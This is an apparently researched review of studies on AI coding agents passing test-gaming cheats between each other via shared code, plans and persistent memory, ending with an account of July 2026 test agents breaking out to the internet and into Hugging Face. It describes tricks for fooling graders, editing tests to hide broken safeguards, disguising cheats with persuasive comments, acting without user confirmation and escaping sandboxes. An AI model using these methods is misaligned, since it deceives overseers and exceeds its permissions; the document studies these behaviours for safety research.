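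Another proposal, which Vaid leaves for future research, is to delete rejected cheats from the shared record. Gumaan's results suggest testing this carefully. For a single agent, deleting its failed action was the worst remedy for repetition, because it put the agent back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the action with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Teammates who never wrote the cheat would not have this problem with deletion, but they could learn how to cheat from a description.

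## Cheating passed along chains of coding agents

In most of Vaid's experiments, agents read a cheat for the same problem they had to solve. Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Duke University, gave agents only cheats from other problems or earlier interactions. They also followed the cheats through chains of six agents to find out when cheating spreads or dies out.

### Where the first cheats came from

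Hu and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, to cheat. They first trained the models on roughly 47,000 synthetic documents about programming tests and ways to fool them, then on ordinary instruction-following data with every mention of the tricks filtered out. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, rewarding any program that passed a flawed grader. The models learned to use the tricks even though the synthetic documents had all treated them as misconduct.

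Models that had only the documents or only the reinforcement learning passed on almost no cheats. The fully trained Gemma model left the cheat out of its written reasoning in essentially every case, and the fully trained Qwen model omitted or disguised it in about 30% of cases.

These two models served as source agents, supplying code to "clean" agents that had not been trained this way. The clean agents ran on fourteen models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

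### Confirming a cheat with two graders

The lenient grader ran a standard testing tool in the same folder as the submitted files, so a submission could interfere with the tool and make it report success whatever the program computed. The strict grader ran the program in a separate process and compared its answers with the correct ones directly, without using the tool.

A confirmed cheat had to contain one of three known ways of interfering with the tool, pass the lenient grader and fail the strict one. Neither the trick nor a strict-grader failure is enough alone, because a program containing the trick might also solve the problem, and an honest program can fail the strict grader for an unrelated reason. The researchers inspected 400 submissions that met all three conditions, and every one was a cheat.

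The definition misses other kinds of cheating, such as storing the expected answers, so the true rates may be higher. For the same reason, the study could not have detected an agent inventing a new way to cheat.

Flawed graders are common outside such experiments. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five sets of tests for AI agents. Three leading models, told to look for shortcuts but unable to read the graders' code, found ways to pass 22% of the tasks without doing the work.

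### Copying from other problems

Each clean agent read that its team kept a library of solutions that had passed the automatic tests. It then saw 3, 5 or 10 of the source agent's passing submissions, all for other problems, and wrote one program for a new problem. The instructions did not forbid cheating. The table gives the share of submissions that were confirmed cheats:

| Clean agent's model | 3 examples from Qwen | 5 from Qwen | 10 from Qwen | 10 from Gemma |
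|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 74% | 85% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 73% | 77% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 25% | 41% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

Going from 3 to 10 of the Qwen model's examples multiplied the odds of cheating by about 5 for Claude Opus 4.7, but by only 1.2 for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 was also less likely to cheat after just a few examples. Training against many-shot jailbreaking often made models less likely to be jailbroken by a few examples without reducing the effect of adding more.

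The form of the cheat also affected how much models copied it. The Qwen model usually put its cheat in a separate file that looked like ordinary testing code, which another programmer might reasonably reuse. The Gemma model's cheat was usually a bare command with no apparent connection to the problem, and most models copied it less than the Qwen model's.

### GPT-5.5 after a failed attempt

GPT-5.5 rarely cheated in the table's results, where it had only one attempt at each problem. In another experiment, agents whose first submission failed received the error report and could revise their program for up to eight rounds, with the source agent's code still in view. GPT-5.5 then cheated on about 15% of these problems after 3 examples from the Qwen model and 25% after 10, so its low rate on first submissions was not due to an inability to use the cheat.

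These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table because they cover only problems on which the first submission failed, and they count a problem if any later version was a cheat. A constant 2% chance of cheating per round would add up to about 15% over eight rounds, and a 3.5% chance to about 25%. This method also makes Claude Opus 4.7 look better with feedback, at 27% after 3 examples and 18% after 10, because many of its first submissions were cheats that passed, and those problems were not counted.

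Feedback alone probably did not cause GPT-5.5's cheating. When the examples came from the Gemma model, GPT-5.5 received the same kind of feedback but cheated on only 4% to 5% of the problems it had initially failed. GPT-5.5 learned the method from the examples and probably used it because it had failed.

### Cheats in shared memory and written plans

Hu and colleagues also tested a shared memory. In each of 12 rounds, a source agent and a clean agent separately solved the same new problem. Both programs and the lenient grader's verdicts then went into a record that the clean agent could consult in later rounds.

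In another experiment, the source agents wrote plans in ordinary language for clean agents to turn into code. About 72% of the Qwen model's plans and 31% of the Gemma model's contained instructions to cheat. Those instructions were nearly always open in the Qwen plans, but about a third of the Gemma plans that contained them disguised the cheat as a legitimate step.

The next table shows how often clean agents cheated when the Qwen model was the source:

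| Clean agent's model | Code from other problems (5 examples) | Shared memory | Written plan, one attempt | Plan revised after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 29% | 6% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 14% | 13% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 11% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0.4% | 10% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 0% | 13% | 37% |

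Shared memory probably produced less cheating than the library because it started empty and also filled with the clean agent's own work. The last column counts any cheat in up to 16 attempts, so its higher figures are partly due to the extra attempts. When an ordinary model wrote the plans, the clean agents cheated on at most 1% of problems, even with feedback and the same number of attempts.

The results for plans show that agents do more than copy code, because an agent that reads only a description of a cheat must write the code itself. However, the agent had been told to implement the plan, so it may simply have been obeying. The plan also contained no worked example of a successful cheat. The results are therefore good evidence that a description is enough to pass a cheat from one agent to another, but weaker evidence that agents generalise from examples of cheating.

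Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never copied cheating code after seeing five examples of it, but they often carried out a plan to cheat. Claude Opus 5 did the opposite. Weaker models may need someone to explain how to cheat, whereas an open instruction to fool the tests may alert a stronger model to the cheating. Hu and colleagues could not test GPT-5.5 with plans on a large scale because OpenAI's filters blocked the attempt.

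### What happens after the source leaves

In the chain experiments, the source agent supplied examples only to the first clean agent. That agent's passing programs became examples for the next, and so on through six agents running on the same model. Nobody removed cheats, and a program only had to pass the lenient grader to serve as an example.

On the full set of 163 problems, honest solutions generally replaced the cheats. Hu and colleagues then built chains using only problems that were hard for the model being tested, meaning it solved them honestly in at most four of eight attempts. Cheating persisted in several of these chains. It stayed common in Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when the chain started with the Qwen model's cheats. The Gemma model's cheats spread less at first, but cheating became more common as the chain of Gemini agents went on.

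Later agents in those Gemini chains also placed the offending command inside otherwise normal code and added comments explaining why it was needed. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read only the comments and rated them increasingly persuasive from one agent to the next.

Nobody had instructed the agents to persuade each other. Selection is a likely explanation, since agents are more likely to copy a cheat that has a plausible excuse, and their copies then become the next agent's examples. When Hu and colleagues showed agents running on Qwen3-235B five programs from the end of such a chain, 67% of the agents' submissions were cheats, compared with 12% after five programs from the original Gemma model. GPT-5.5 still cheated on less than 3% of its first submissions.

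### When a cheat spreads and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues summarise the conditions for spread in one number, the propagation factor:

R = kθ₁/u₀

Each agent sees k examples. θ₁ is the probability that an agent cheats when exactly one of its examples is a cheat. u₀ is the probability that it passes the lenient grader without a confirmed cheat when none of its examples is a cheat. For simplicity, u₀ can be called the agent's honest success rate.

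To see where the formula comes from, let x be the share of cheats among the programs that one agent passes on, and suppose that x is small. The next agent draws k of them, so the chance that it sees exactly one cheat is about kx, and the chance that it sees more than one is negligible. It therefore produces a cheat in about kxθ₁ of its attempts. Nearly all its other passing programs are honest, and they make up about u₀ of its attempts. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the share of cheats in what it passes on:

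new share ≈ kθ₁x/u₀ = R·x

R works like the reproduction number of an infection. Suppose that each agent sees 5 examples and that a single cheat among them leads to a new cheat 10% of the time. If the honest success rate is 0.4, R is 5 × 0.1/0.4 = 1.25, and a 1% share of cheats would grow to about 3.8% after six agents. If the honest success rate is 0.8, R is 0.625, and the same 1% would shrink to about 0.06%. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases. Failed attempts never enter the library, so agents that program better spread less cheating because they leave more honest programs for the next agent to read.

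Hu and colleagues proved, under several assumptions, that a small share of cheats grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Each agent must draw its examples independently and at random from everything the previous agent passed on, and may draw the same one twice. Its chances of cheating and of passing without a cheat must depend only on how many of its examples are cheats, in the same way for every agent in the chain. It must never cheat without having seen a cheat, its honest success rate must be above zero, and it must have some chance of passing whatever mix of examples it sees.

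Cheating that is already common may persist even if R is below 1. It may also die out when R is above 1, because an agent that makes few attempts may produce no cheats by chance. Hu and colleagues also derived how many attempts per agent are enough to make survival likely.

Real agents can break these assumptions. Some of Vaid's agents cheated before seeing any other agent cheat, so cheating could return in such a team even after every copy of a cheat had disappeared. In the Gemini chains, agents' responses changed because the cheats came with better justifications over time. To allow for this, Hu and colleagues measured R separately for cheats with and without a justification. On hard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an R of 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) for cheats with a justification and below 1 for cheats without one. On the full set of problems, R was below 1 for both kinds and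 cheating declined.

The formula predicted that cheating would stop growing once known correct solutions made up about 53% of the candidate programs. The researchers also tested this prediction by mixing such solutions into the Gemini chains. Cheating grew with none added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three repetitions of the chain had stopped passing on cheats by the third agent. A few runs on one model cannot establish the exact threshold, but they support the idea that honest solutions can stop a cheat from spreading even if agents remain just as willing to copy it.

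Honest alternatives also mattered in an experiment where Hu and colleagues gave an agent four candidate solutions, one of them from a source agent, and asked it to write the team's final program. When the source's candidate had passed the lenient grader and no honest one had, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered a cheat in 13% to 43% of cases, depending on the source. The rate was below 1% when an honest candidate had also passed.

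### Reviewing the code

Hu and colleagues also tried having agents review their own code before it was used, in the experiment where the Qwen model wrote the plans. In this self-review, they prompted each agent to check whether its program really solved the problem or only exploited the tests, and to rewrite it if necessary. Cheating fell in every model tested, but most models still cheated sometimes.

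In self-review, a model may misjudge its own conduct. Hu and colleagues questioned a smaller Qwen model that they had trained to cheat under instructions that condemned cheating. It correctly identified the tricks as reward hacking when asked about them in general, but often described them as safeguards against reward hacking when asked about its own use of them.

A separate verifier, a model that accepted or rejected each submission, blocked most cheats. Most verifiers accepted more cheats when told that the program had passed all its tests, so a mistake by the lenient grader could mislead the verifier too. When rejected work went back for revision with the verifier's comments, every verifier reduced the number of cheats the team delivered, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. But the researchers confirmed by hand that these strict verifiers also rejected some correct solutions.

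Rejecting honest programs also makes a verifier less effective at limiting the spread of cheats. If a verifier accepts a fraction a_H of cheats and a_N of honest passing programs, the propagation factor changes from R to R × a_H/a_N. Rejecting half of each leaves the factor unchanged, because cheats make up the same share of the programs that remain. If R is 3.4, a verifier that accepts 90% of honest programs must accept fewer than about 26% of cheats to stop them from spreading.

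This calculation assumes that the next agent never sees rejected work. Vaid left rejected cheats in the team's record, and many agents still cheated after reading them. A verifier that keeps cheats out of the finished product therefore may not stop other agents from learning them, unless the system also hides rejected work.

### Why studies rank the models differently

Claude Opus 4.7 readily copied cheats from the Qwen model, while GPT-5.5 almost never did so on its first submission. Vaid found nearly the reverse. Every OpenAI model in that study copied a teammate's cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The two studies tested different models for copying, so their results don't conflict about any particular model.

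Part of the difference may reflect improvements in Anthropic's training. Copying fell sharply from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 never copied in Vaid's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour. Zhong and colleagues had already found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. But Sonnet 4.6 rarely copied cheating code, so copying did not fall steadily from one Claude model to the next.

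The experiments also gave the models different choices. Unlike Vaid's agents, Hu and colleagues' agents could solve their problems honestly, and their instructions contained neither a ban on cheating nor an invitation to report difficulties. A model that readily reports a broken test would do well in Vaid's experiments but have less opportunity to do so in the others. The cheats also differed, since most of Vaid's agents wrote special cases into their programs instead of making the test run report success.

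*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models the same tasks, which offered tempting shortcuts. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and varied sharply with the style of post-training.

However, the ranking of models by how often they cheat can change from one test to another. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the official solution and tests in a folder that agents could find, and recorded whether the agents opened those files. Without a warning, Claude Opus 5 opened them in 31% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35%. On Zhong and colleagues' impossible problems, the same two models and two others all cheated at least 78% of the time. On another set of programming tasks, none of the four cheated more than 2% of the time. GLM-5.2, one of the four, cheated most often in the folder test and least often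 on the impossible problems.

Instructions also had a large effect. When Roth and colleagues told agents not to open solution or test files, the rate fell to 1% for Opus 5 and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it noted that prompts and task wording can affect such rates. GPT-5.5's low cheating rate on first submissions is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI's other models will behave.

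Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent. It was among the models that copied most from the Qwen source, and it opened the forbidden files more often than any other model Roth and colleagues tested. With a general warning against unintended shortcuts, the other four models opened the files less often, but Gemini's rate was 48% of tasks without the warning and 60% with it.

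## Agents with persistent memory

Persistent memory is the notes or transcripts that an agent carries from one session into later ones. The agent's software puts this text back into the input, so a single experience can influence the agent for months even though its weights never change.

In the earlier notation, P(y | c, x; w), the context c now contains a memory that depends on the agent's whole history, so two agents with identical weights can respond differently to the same request. A developer who tests a model only with an empty memory may learn little about how it will behave after a hundred sessions with one user.

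### How agents keep memory

The simplest memory is a complete transcript of what the user, the agent and its tools produced in an earlier session. Many agents instead use a tool to write notes in a memory file, which the software loads at the start of later sessions. Other systems store past cases, each with an action and its outcome, and retrieve the ones that most resemble the current task. Some also have the model condense finished work into general strategies.

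A transcript preserves the circumstances of an event, while a note contains only what the model wrote down. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) likens transcripts to a person's memory of particular events, and notes to general knowledge. Retrieved cases usually include how well each action turned out, which makes them much like examples labelled "successful".

In Vaid's experiments, notes passed on little or none of a cheat's influence, but some of Hu and colleagues' agents copied cheats from a shared memory. Whether memory spreads misconduct therefore seems to depend on what it contains and how the agent uses it.

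### Ten games with full memory

In the word game Wordle, a player has a few attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* describes a version in which an agent can browse simulated files, one of which contains the answer. A program records a hack whenever the agent opens that file. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games, with every earlier game in the series still in context.

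The agents often needed several games to find the file but then opened it in almost every later game. The researchers call hacking "addictive", but a high rate of repetition could arise without any learning if some runs were prone to hacking from the start. Suppose half of the runs hack in 90% of games and the other half never hack. The hack rate after an earlier hack would then be 90%, twice the overall rate of 45%, even though no agent had changed.

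The late first hacks are evidence against this explanation. A run with a constant hack rate of 90% would have only a 0.1% chance of starting with three games without a hack. A run with a constant rate of 20% could easily have a late first hack, but it would then have hacks in only 20% of the remaining games. A late first hack followed by hacks in nearly every game implies that something changed during the run.

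A run with its first hack in game 2 has eight later games in which the hack could be repeated, while a run with its first hack in game 9 has one. If the repetition rate pools all these games, it mostly reflects runs in which hacking began early. Reporting the runs in which it began late separately would show whether the hack was also repeated almost every time in those.

Even if something did change, it may only have been the agent's knowledge of where the file was. In a related experiment, the researchers varied how hard the file was to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time when the prompt gave the file's location, and never when they had to look for it. These models were already willing to hack and lacked only the location. Memory could likewise supply the location to an agent that has found the file once. This account fits one run in which Gemini's written reasoning recalled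 that a file had worked in the previous game and considered trying the same approach again.

The researchers report no comparison group that played ten games without memory, so it is unclear how often the same models would have found the file anyway. Moving the file between games would also help separate an agent's knowledge of the file's location from its willingness to look. The standard Wordle instructions did not forbid opening other files, so some agents may not have regarded doing so as cheating.

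### Records of past success

Memory that contains no misconduct can still weaken a model's refusals. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean harmful changes in agents that improve themselves, including agents that change only their memory.

Shao and colleagues had an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B do three rounds of work on 50 ordinary software problems and condense its experience into strategies. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious programs. Without the strategies, the agent refused 159 requests (99.4%), and 1 attack (0.6%) succeeded. With the strategies in its context, it refused 87 (54.4%), and 33 attacks (20.6%) succeeded. In the remaining 40 cases, it neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

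The strategies came from fixing bugs, so they probably taught the agent nothing about malicious software. They may have led it to act like an assistant that completes whatever task it receives. But the experiment did not compare them with neutral text of the same length, and in tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, long inputs alone made some models refuse less often. The prompt also changed, now encouraging the agent to learn from earlier successes. The result shows that adding such a memory can be dangerous, but not which part of the change caused the harm.

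Retrieved cases provide clearer evidence of learning because the agent can see which actions succeeded. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 situations in which an agent had to sell a product, serve a customer, or give medical or financial advice. Each came with three past successes and three past failures, written so that a harmful shortcut had earned the best ratings. In one situation, a customer asks about the exchange policy, and the agent issues a refund because refunds have earned high satisfaction scores. In another, someone has been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offers reassurance and suggests deep breathing.

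None of the seven models tested made such choices without memory. The next table shows how many of each model's responses with memory an AI judge considered harmful, out of ten situations of each kind, in one run of the experiment. Human judges disagreed with the AI judge on at most two of the 40 responses per model.

| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
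| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes make a model's safety training more likely to override its memory. When a user with a gunshot wound asked whether to go to hospital, Claude Sonnet 4 urged immediate emergency care and noted that this advice had received low ratings. The explanation is incomplete, since the same model followed its memory in six of the ten medical situations.

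These agents did learn what the customers overseeing them reward, but the lesson was easy. In the customer service prompt, for example, Shao and colleagues defined success as a high satisfaction score and said that the memory held the success rate of each available action. An agent only had to choose the action with the best record, so the experiment does not show that it could invent a new way to please the customer. The researchers also wrote the records themselves, so the rates do not show how often ordinary experience would produce such a memory.

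Researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that built up its own memory, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly deteriorated. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before this and received a high rating, after which it began to favour refunds. This is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is the logs of one simulation. Deleting the record of that refund from the agent's memory and rerunning the later rounds would test it directly.

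A smaller experiment gave agents broken tools and checked whether they invented results. When the agents also had memories of past plans, the number of invented results rose from 19 to 22 out of 30 for Qwen3-Coder-480B, and from 18 to 21 for GPT-4.1. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

### Notes from legitimate test repairs

An agent can also start cheating because of memories of legitimate work. Liang and colleagues gave agents small programs that were correct but failed an outdated test. The right fix was to update the test, and the agents could not edit the program. Nobody told them which fix to make. Each agent completed ten such tasks in separate sessions and kept its own notes, which often included a rule to update the test whenever the program failed it.

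The agents then attempted 348 impossible software repair tasks from Zhong and colleagues. The instructions forbid changing the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% of runs with its notes. Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

These figures count a run as honest if it reached the limit of 300 messages without finishing. Memory changed how often this happened, so Liang and colleagues also reported results for finished runs alone:

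| Model | Increase with notes, all runs | Finished runs, no memory | Finished runs, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 points | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 points | 30% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 points | 88% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 points | 60% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 point | 22% | 34% |

The increase for Opus 4.8 is large by either measure. For Opus 4.7, much of the increase seems to come from finishing more runs. Fable 5 finished fewer runs with notes (about 56%, compared with 82% without them), which hid an increase in cheating among the runs it did finish. This weakens the impression that Fable 5 was unaffected, although finished runs are not a fair sample either, since a cheat that passes the tests ends a run early. Within the Sonnet and Opus families, notes increased cheating more in the newer model by either measure.

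On one task, Opus 4.8 first observed that its notes concerned a different kind of project and left the test alone. After a failed submission, it decided that the task matched its notes after all and edited the test. It cheated on this task in all six runs with notes and in one of six without them. On another task, Sonnet 5 dismissed the ban on changing tests as standard wording. In both cases, the memory gave the agent a reason to ignore an explicit instruction.

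Liang and colleagues also reversed the original situation by writing 50 small safeguards in which the program was wrong and the test was right. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. One permission check gave administrator rights to unknown users. Across the five Claude models, agents with notes hid this defect in 33 of 60 sessions, compared with none of 15 without memory. In 30 of those sessions, they rewrote the test to require that an unknown user be able to delete things, so a later, correct repair of the program would fail the test.

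None of the remembered sessions contained a cheat, so the agents had no example of successful evasion to learn from. They transferred a legitimate repair method, rather than a strategy for fooling an overseer, to new tasks where using it amounted to cheating.

The size of the effect is uncertain because each model wrote only six series of notes. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of the broken safeguards after five repair sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. This irregular pattern suggests that the results depend heavily on the wording of a few notes. The published error margins do not include this source of variation.

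### Overgeneralising when writing and when acting

An agent can take a lesson too far when it writes a note or when it acts on one. Liang and colleagues separate these errors by comparing the situations in which a lesson applies with those that the memory covers. Let H be the history of the original sessions and m the memory. sc(H) is the set of situations in which the history justifies the lesson, and sc(m) is the set that the memory's wording covers. Suppose an agent applies the lesson in a situation x outside sc(H):

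- If x is in sc(m), the agent followed a note that was too broad, so the error occurred in writing.
- If x is not in sc(m), the agent went further than its memory did, so the error occurred in acting.

Their minimal example has one context, c₀, in which the agent should act directly. Everywhere else, acting directly is harmful and the agent should check first. A note can keep the context or drop it:

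m_full = (act, c₀)

m_gist = (act, ·)

An agent that follows m_full exactly acts directly only in c₀ and does no harm. With m_gist, it acts directly in every context, so its rate of harmful actions is P(x ≠ c₀), the share of later tasks that come from other contexts. If one in five later tasks comes from c₀, the agent does harm in the other 80%, even though what it remembers is still correct for c₀. An agent that acts directly outside c₀ even with m_full has overgeneralised when acting.

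Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with human confirmation, which is a form of oversight. An agent asked before a minor deletion, and the user replied that there was no need to check. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote in a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, it sent about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account without asking. It did this in all ten trials with the note and in none of the ten without it.

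Across 200 simulated high-stakes requests, Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in less than 1% of trials when it had no memory and in about 80% when it had notes. For Fable 5, the rate rose from about 1% to 5%. AI judges rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the user's instruction.

Memory can also distort the judgment of a model that checks other people's work. After users asked for strict criticism, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory. After users asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions instead of 22%. A reviewer that carries memory between sessions could therefore become too strict or too lenient without anyone trying to influence it.

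### Notes compared with transcripts

A transcript repeats the original session, so its wording cannot cover too much. Any harm it causes must come from how the agent acts on it. The next table compares the two kinds of memory on the broken safeguards and shows how often each model hid the defect after ten repair sessions:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
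| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Every model hid more defects with notes than with transcripts, and only Sonnet 4.6 hid more with transcripts than without memory. Fable 5's figures are harder to interpret because a safety classifier stopped 39% of its sessions with notes and 91% of those with transcripts. Excluding the stopped sessions, its rate of hiding defects with notes was still only about 9%.

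Transcripts had more influence in the confirmation tests. They raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking to about 33%. Opus 4.8 did so in about 16% of trials with either kind of memory. When Sonnet 4.6 had to carry out a batch of decisions labelled as reviewed, one of which was wrong, either kind of memory raised its rate to about 83%. Liang and colleagues could not explain why batches made such a difference.

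The gap between notes and transcripts does not measure how much harm comes from writing too broadly, because notes are also shorter than transcripts and often read like instructions, which may make an agent more likely to follow them. Researchers could isolate the effect of breadth by giving agents pairs of notes that differ only in whether they mention the original context.

Vaid found the opposite, that a continued conversation influenced agents more than notes did. One difference is that Vaid's agents continued their own conversation, whereas Liang and colleagues quoted the transcript in a user message. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that some models may follow a transcript quoted this way less than their own earlier answers. The notes also differed. Those in the repair experiment came from ten similar sessions and often contained an explicit procedure, while Vaid's agents wrote theirs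 after a single problem.

### Why reading the notes is not enough

Agents write their notes in ordinary language, so a person or another model could review them and delete dangerous ones. But they would find nothing malicious in a note about updating old tests, which is true and useful, because its harm depends on a later task they cannot see.

Narrow permission notes can also be almost as dangerous as broad ones. Liang and colleagues had AI judges rate permission notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. Notes in the three narrowest levels led to unsafe actions in 79% of trials, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but its notes still made it more likely to act without checking. Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared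 with 69% to 94% of the Claude models' notes.

Even screening for openly harmful goals is unreliable. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that such goals could remain in memory through 100 unrelated sessions. In their study, a later agent still carried out the goals in 34% of runs with an AI auditor, compared with 71% without one.

Checking the finished work for obvious signs, such as missing tests, would also miss much of the damage. When Claude models hid a broken safeguard after ten repair sessions, they never deleted a test or an assertion (the line in a test that states the expected result). In 79% of cases, they kept the test's call to the program and changed only the expected answer. In most of the rest, they chose an input that avoided the defect.

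Liang and colleagues recommend testing each agent with its memory loaded, including on tasks unlike those that produced the memory. This takes more work than testing the model once, because each agent has its own memory, which keeps changing.

### Attempts to limit the harm

Shao and colleagues told agents that their memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently. For the agent with software strategies, this lowered the share of successful attacks from 20.6% to 13.1% and raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the refusals lost when the agent was given memory. In the situations with retrieved cases, the average rate of harmful responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction did not measurably reduce the agent's performance on a set of 50 software problems. It still solved 60% of them, compared with 46% before it had any memory.

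General warnings do not reliably prevent the harm either. In the confirmation tests, the agents already had instructions to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when appropriate. In the impossible software tasks, Opus 4.8 cheated in most runs once it had its notes, despite a ban on changing the tests.

When the memory file already contained a long, harmless user profile with unrelated information, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%, because fewer of its new notes stated a standing rule. Notes that did state such a rule were as dangerous as before. The other Claude models tested did not improve consistently, and GPT-5.6 improved only slightly.

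Training may make a model less susceptible to misleading memories. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with small models that set themselves problems, solved them and updated their own weights based on the results. They added a supervisor, a separate language model that reviewed the problems, plans, reasoning and answers. A summary of its criticisms went into the models' instructions for the next round of training.

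They tested the outcome on 41 situations adapted from Shao and colleagues' work, again with memories that favoured a harmful shortcut. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model avoided the shortcut in 61.0% of them before this training, 34.1% after training without the supervisor and 73.2% after training with it. With a fixed set of safety instructions during training, the figure was only 43.9%, so the supervisor's feedback probably did more than a general reminder would.

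This was the best result among six models. For the other five, the supervisor improved resistance by 0 to 24 percentage points, and three of them still resisted less often than before they trained themselves. With only 41 situations, each one changes the rate by 2.4 points.

The supervisor's instructions also listed unnecessary freebies as an example of reward hacking. This example is close to the refund situations in the test, so it may have helped the models in customer service. It cannot explain the whole gain, because the 8-billion-parameter model improved least in customer service (from 20% to 40%) and most in finance (from 40% to 100%).

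The method used the supervisor's feedback to train the models' weights, so it cannot repair the memory of an agent already in use. It addresses how a model acts on its memories, but much of the harm in Liang and colleagues' experiments seems to have started with how the agents wrote their notes.

To address that problem, Liang and colleagues propose training models to record the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission, instead of a general rule. They also suggest that software should ask the user before an agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They tested neither idea. Asking again would restore the check that the user had waived, but would remove some of the convenience that the memory was meant to provide. Better notes may help less than they appear to, because agents also overgeneralised from transcripts, which already contained all the circumstances.

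## The test agents that shared exploits in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network, and about 700 joined the intrusion. These agents found the cheats themselves, whereas researchers supplied the first cheat in most of the copying experiments described earlier.

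OpenAI published its account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August 2026. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described the agents' conduct from 7 to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the board.

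### From the first note to the intrusion

The tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. In some tasks, the flaw cannot be used to get the flag. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. They all shared this store, so they could also leave messages there for one another.

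| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from such notes; around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and the internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
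| 4–6 July | Agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory, which erases the board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start new boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posts them on the board |
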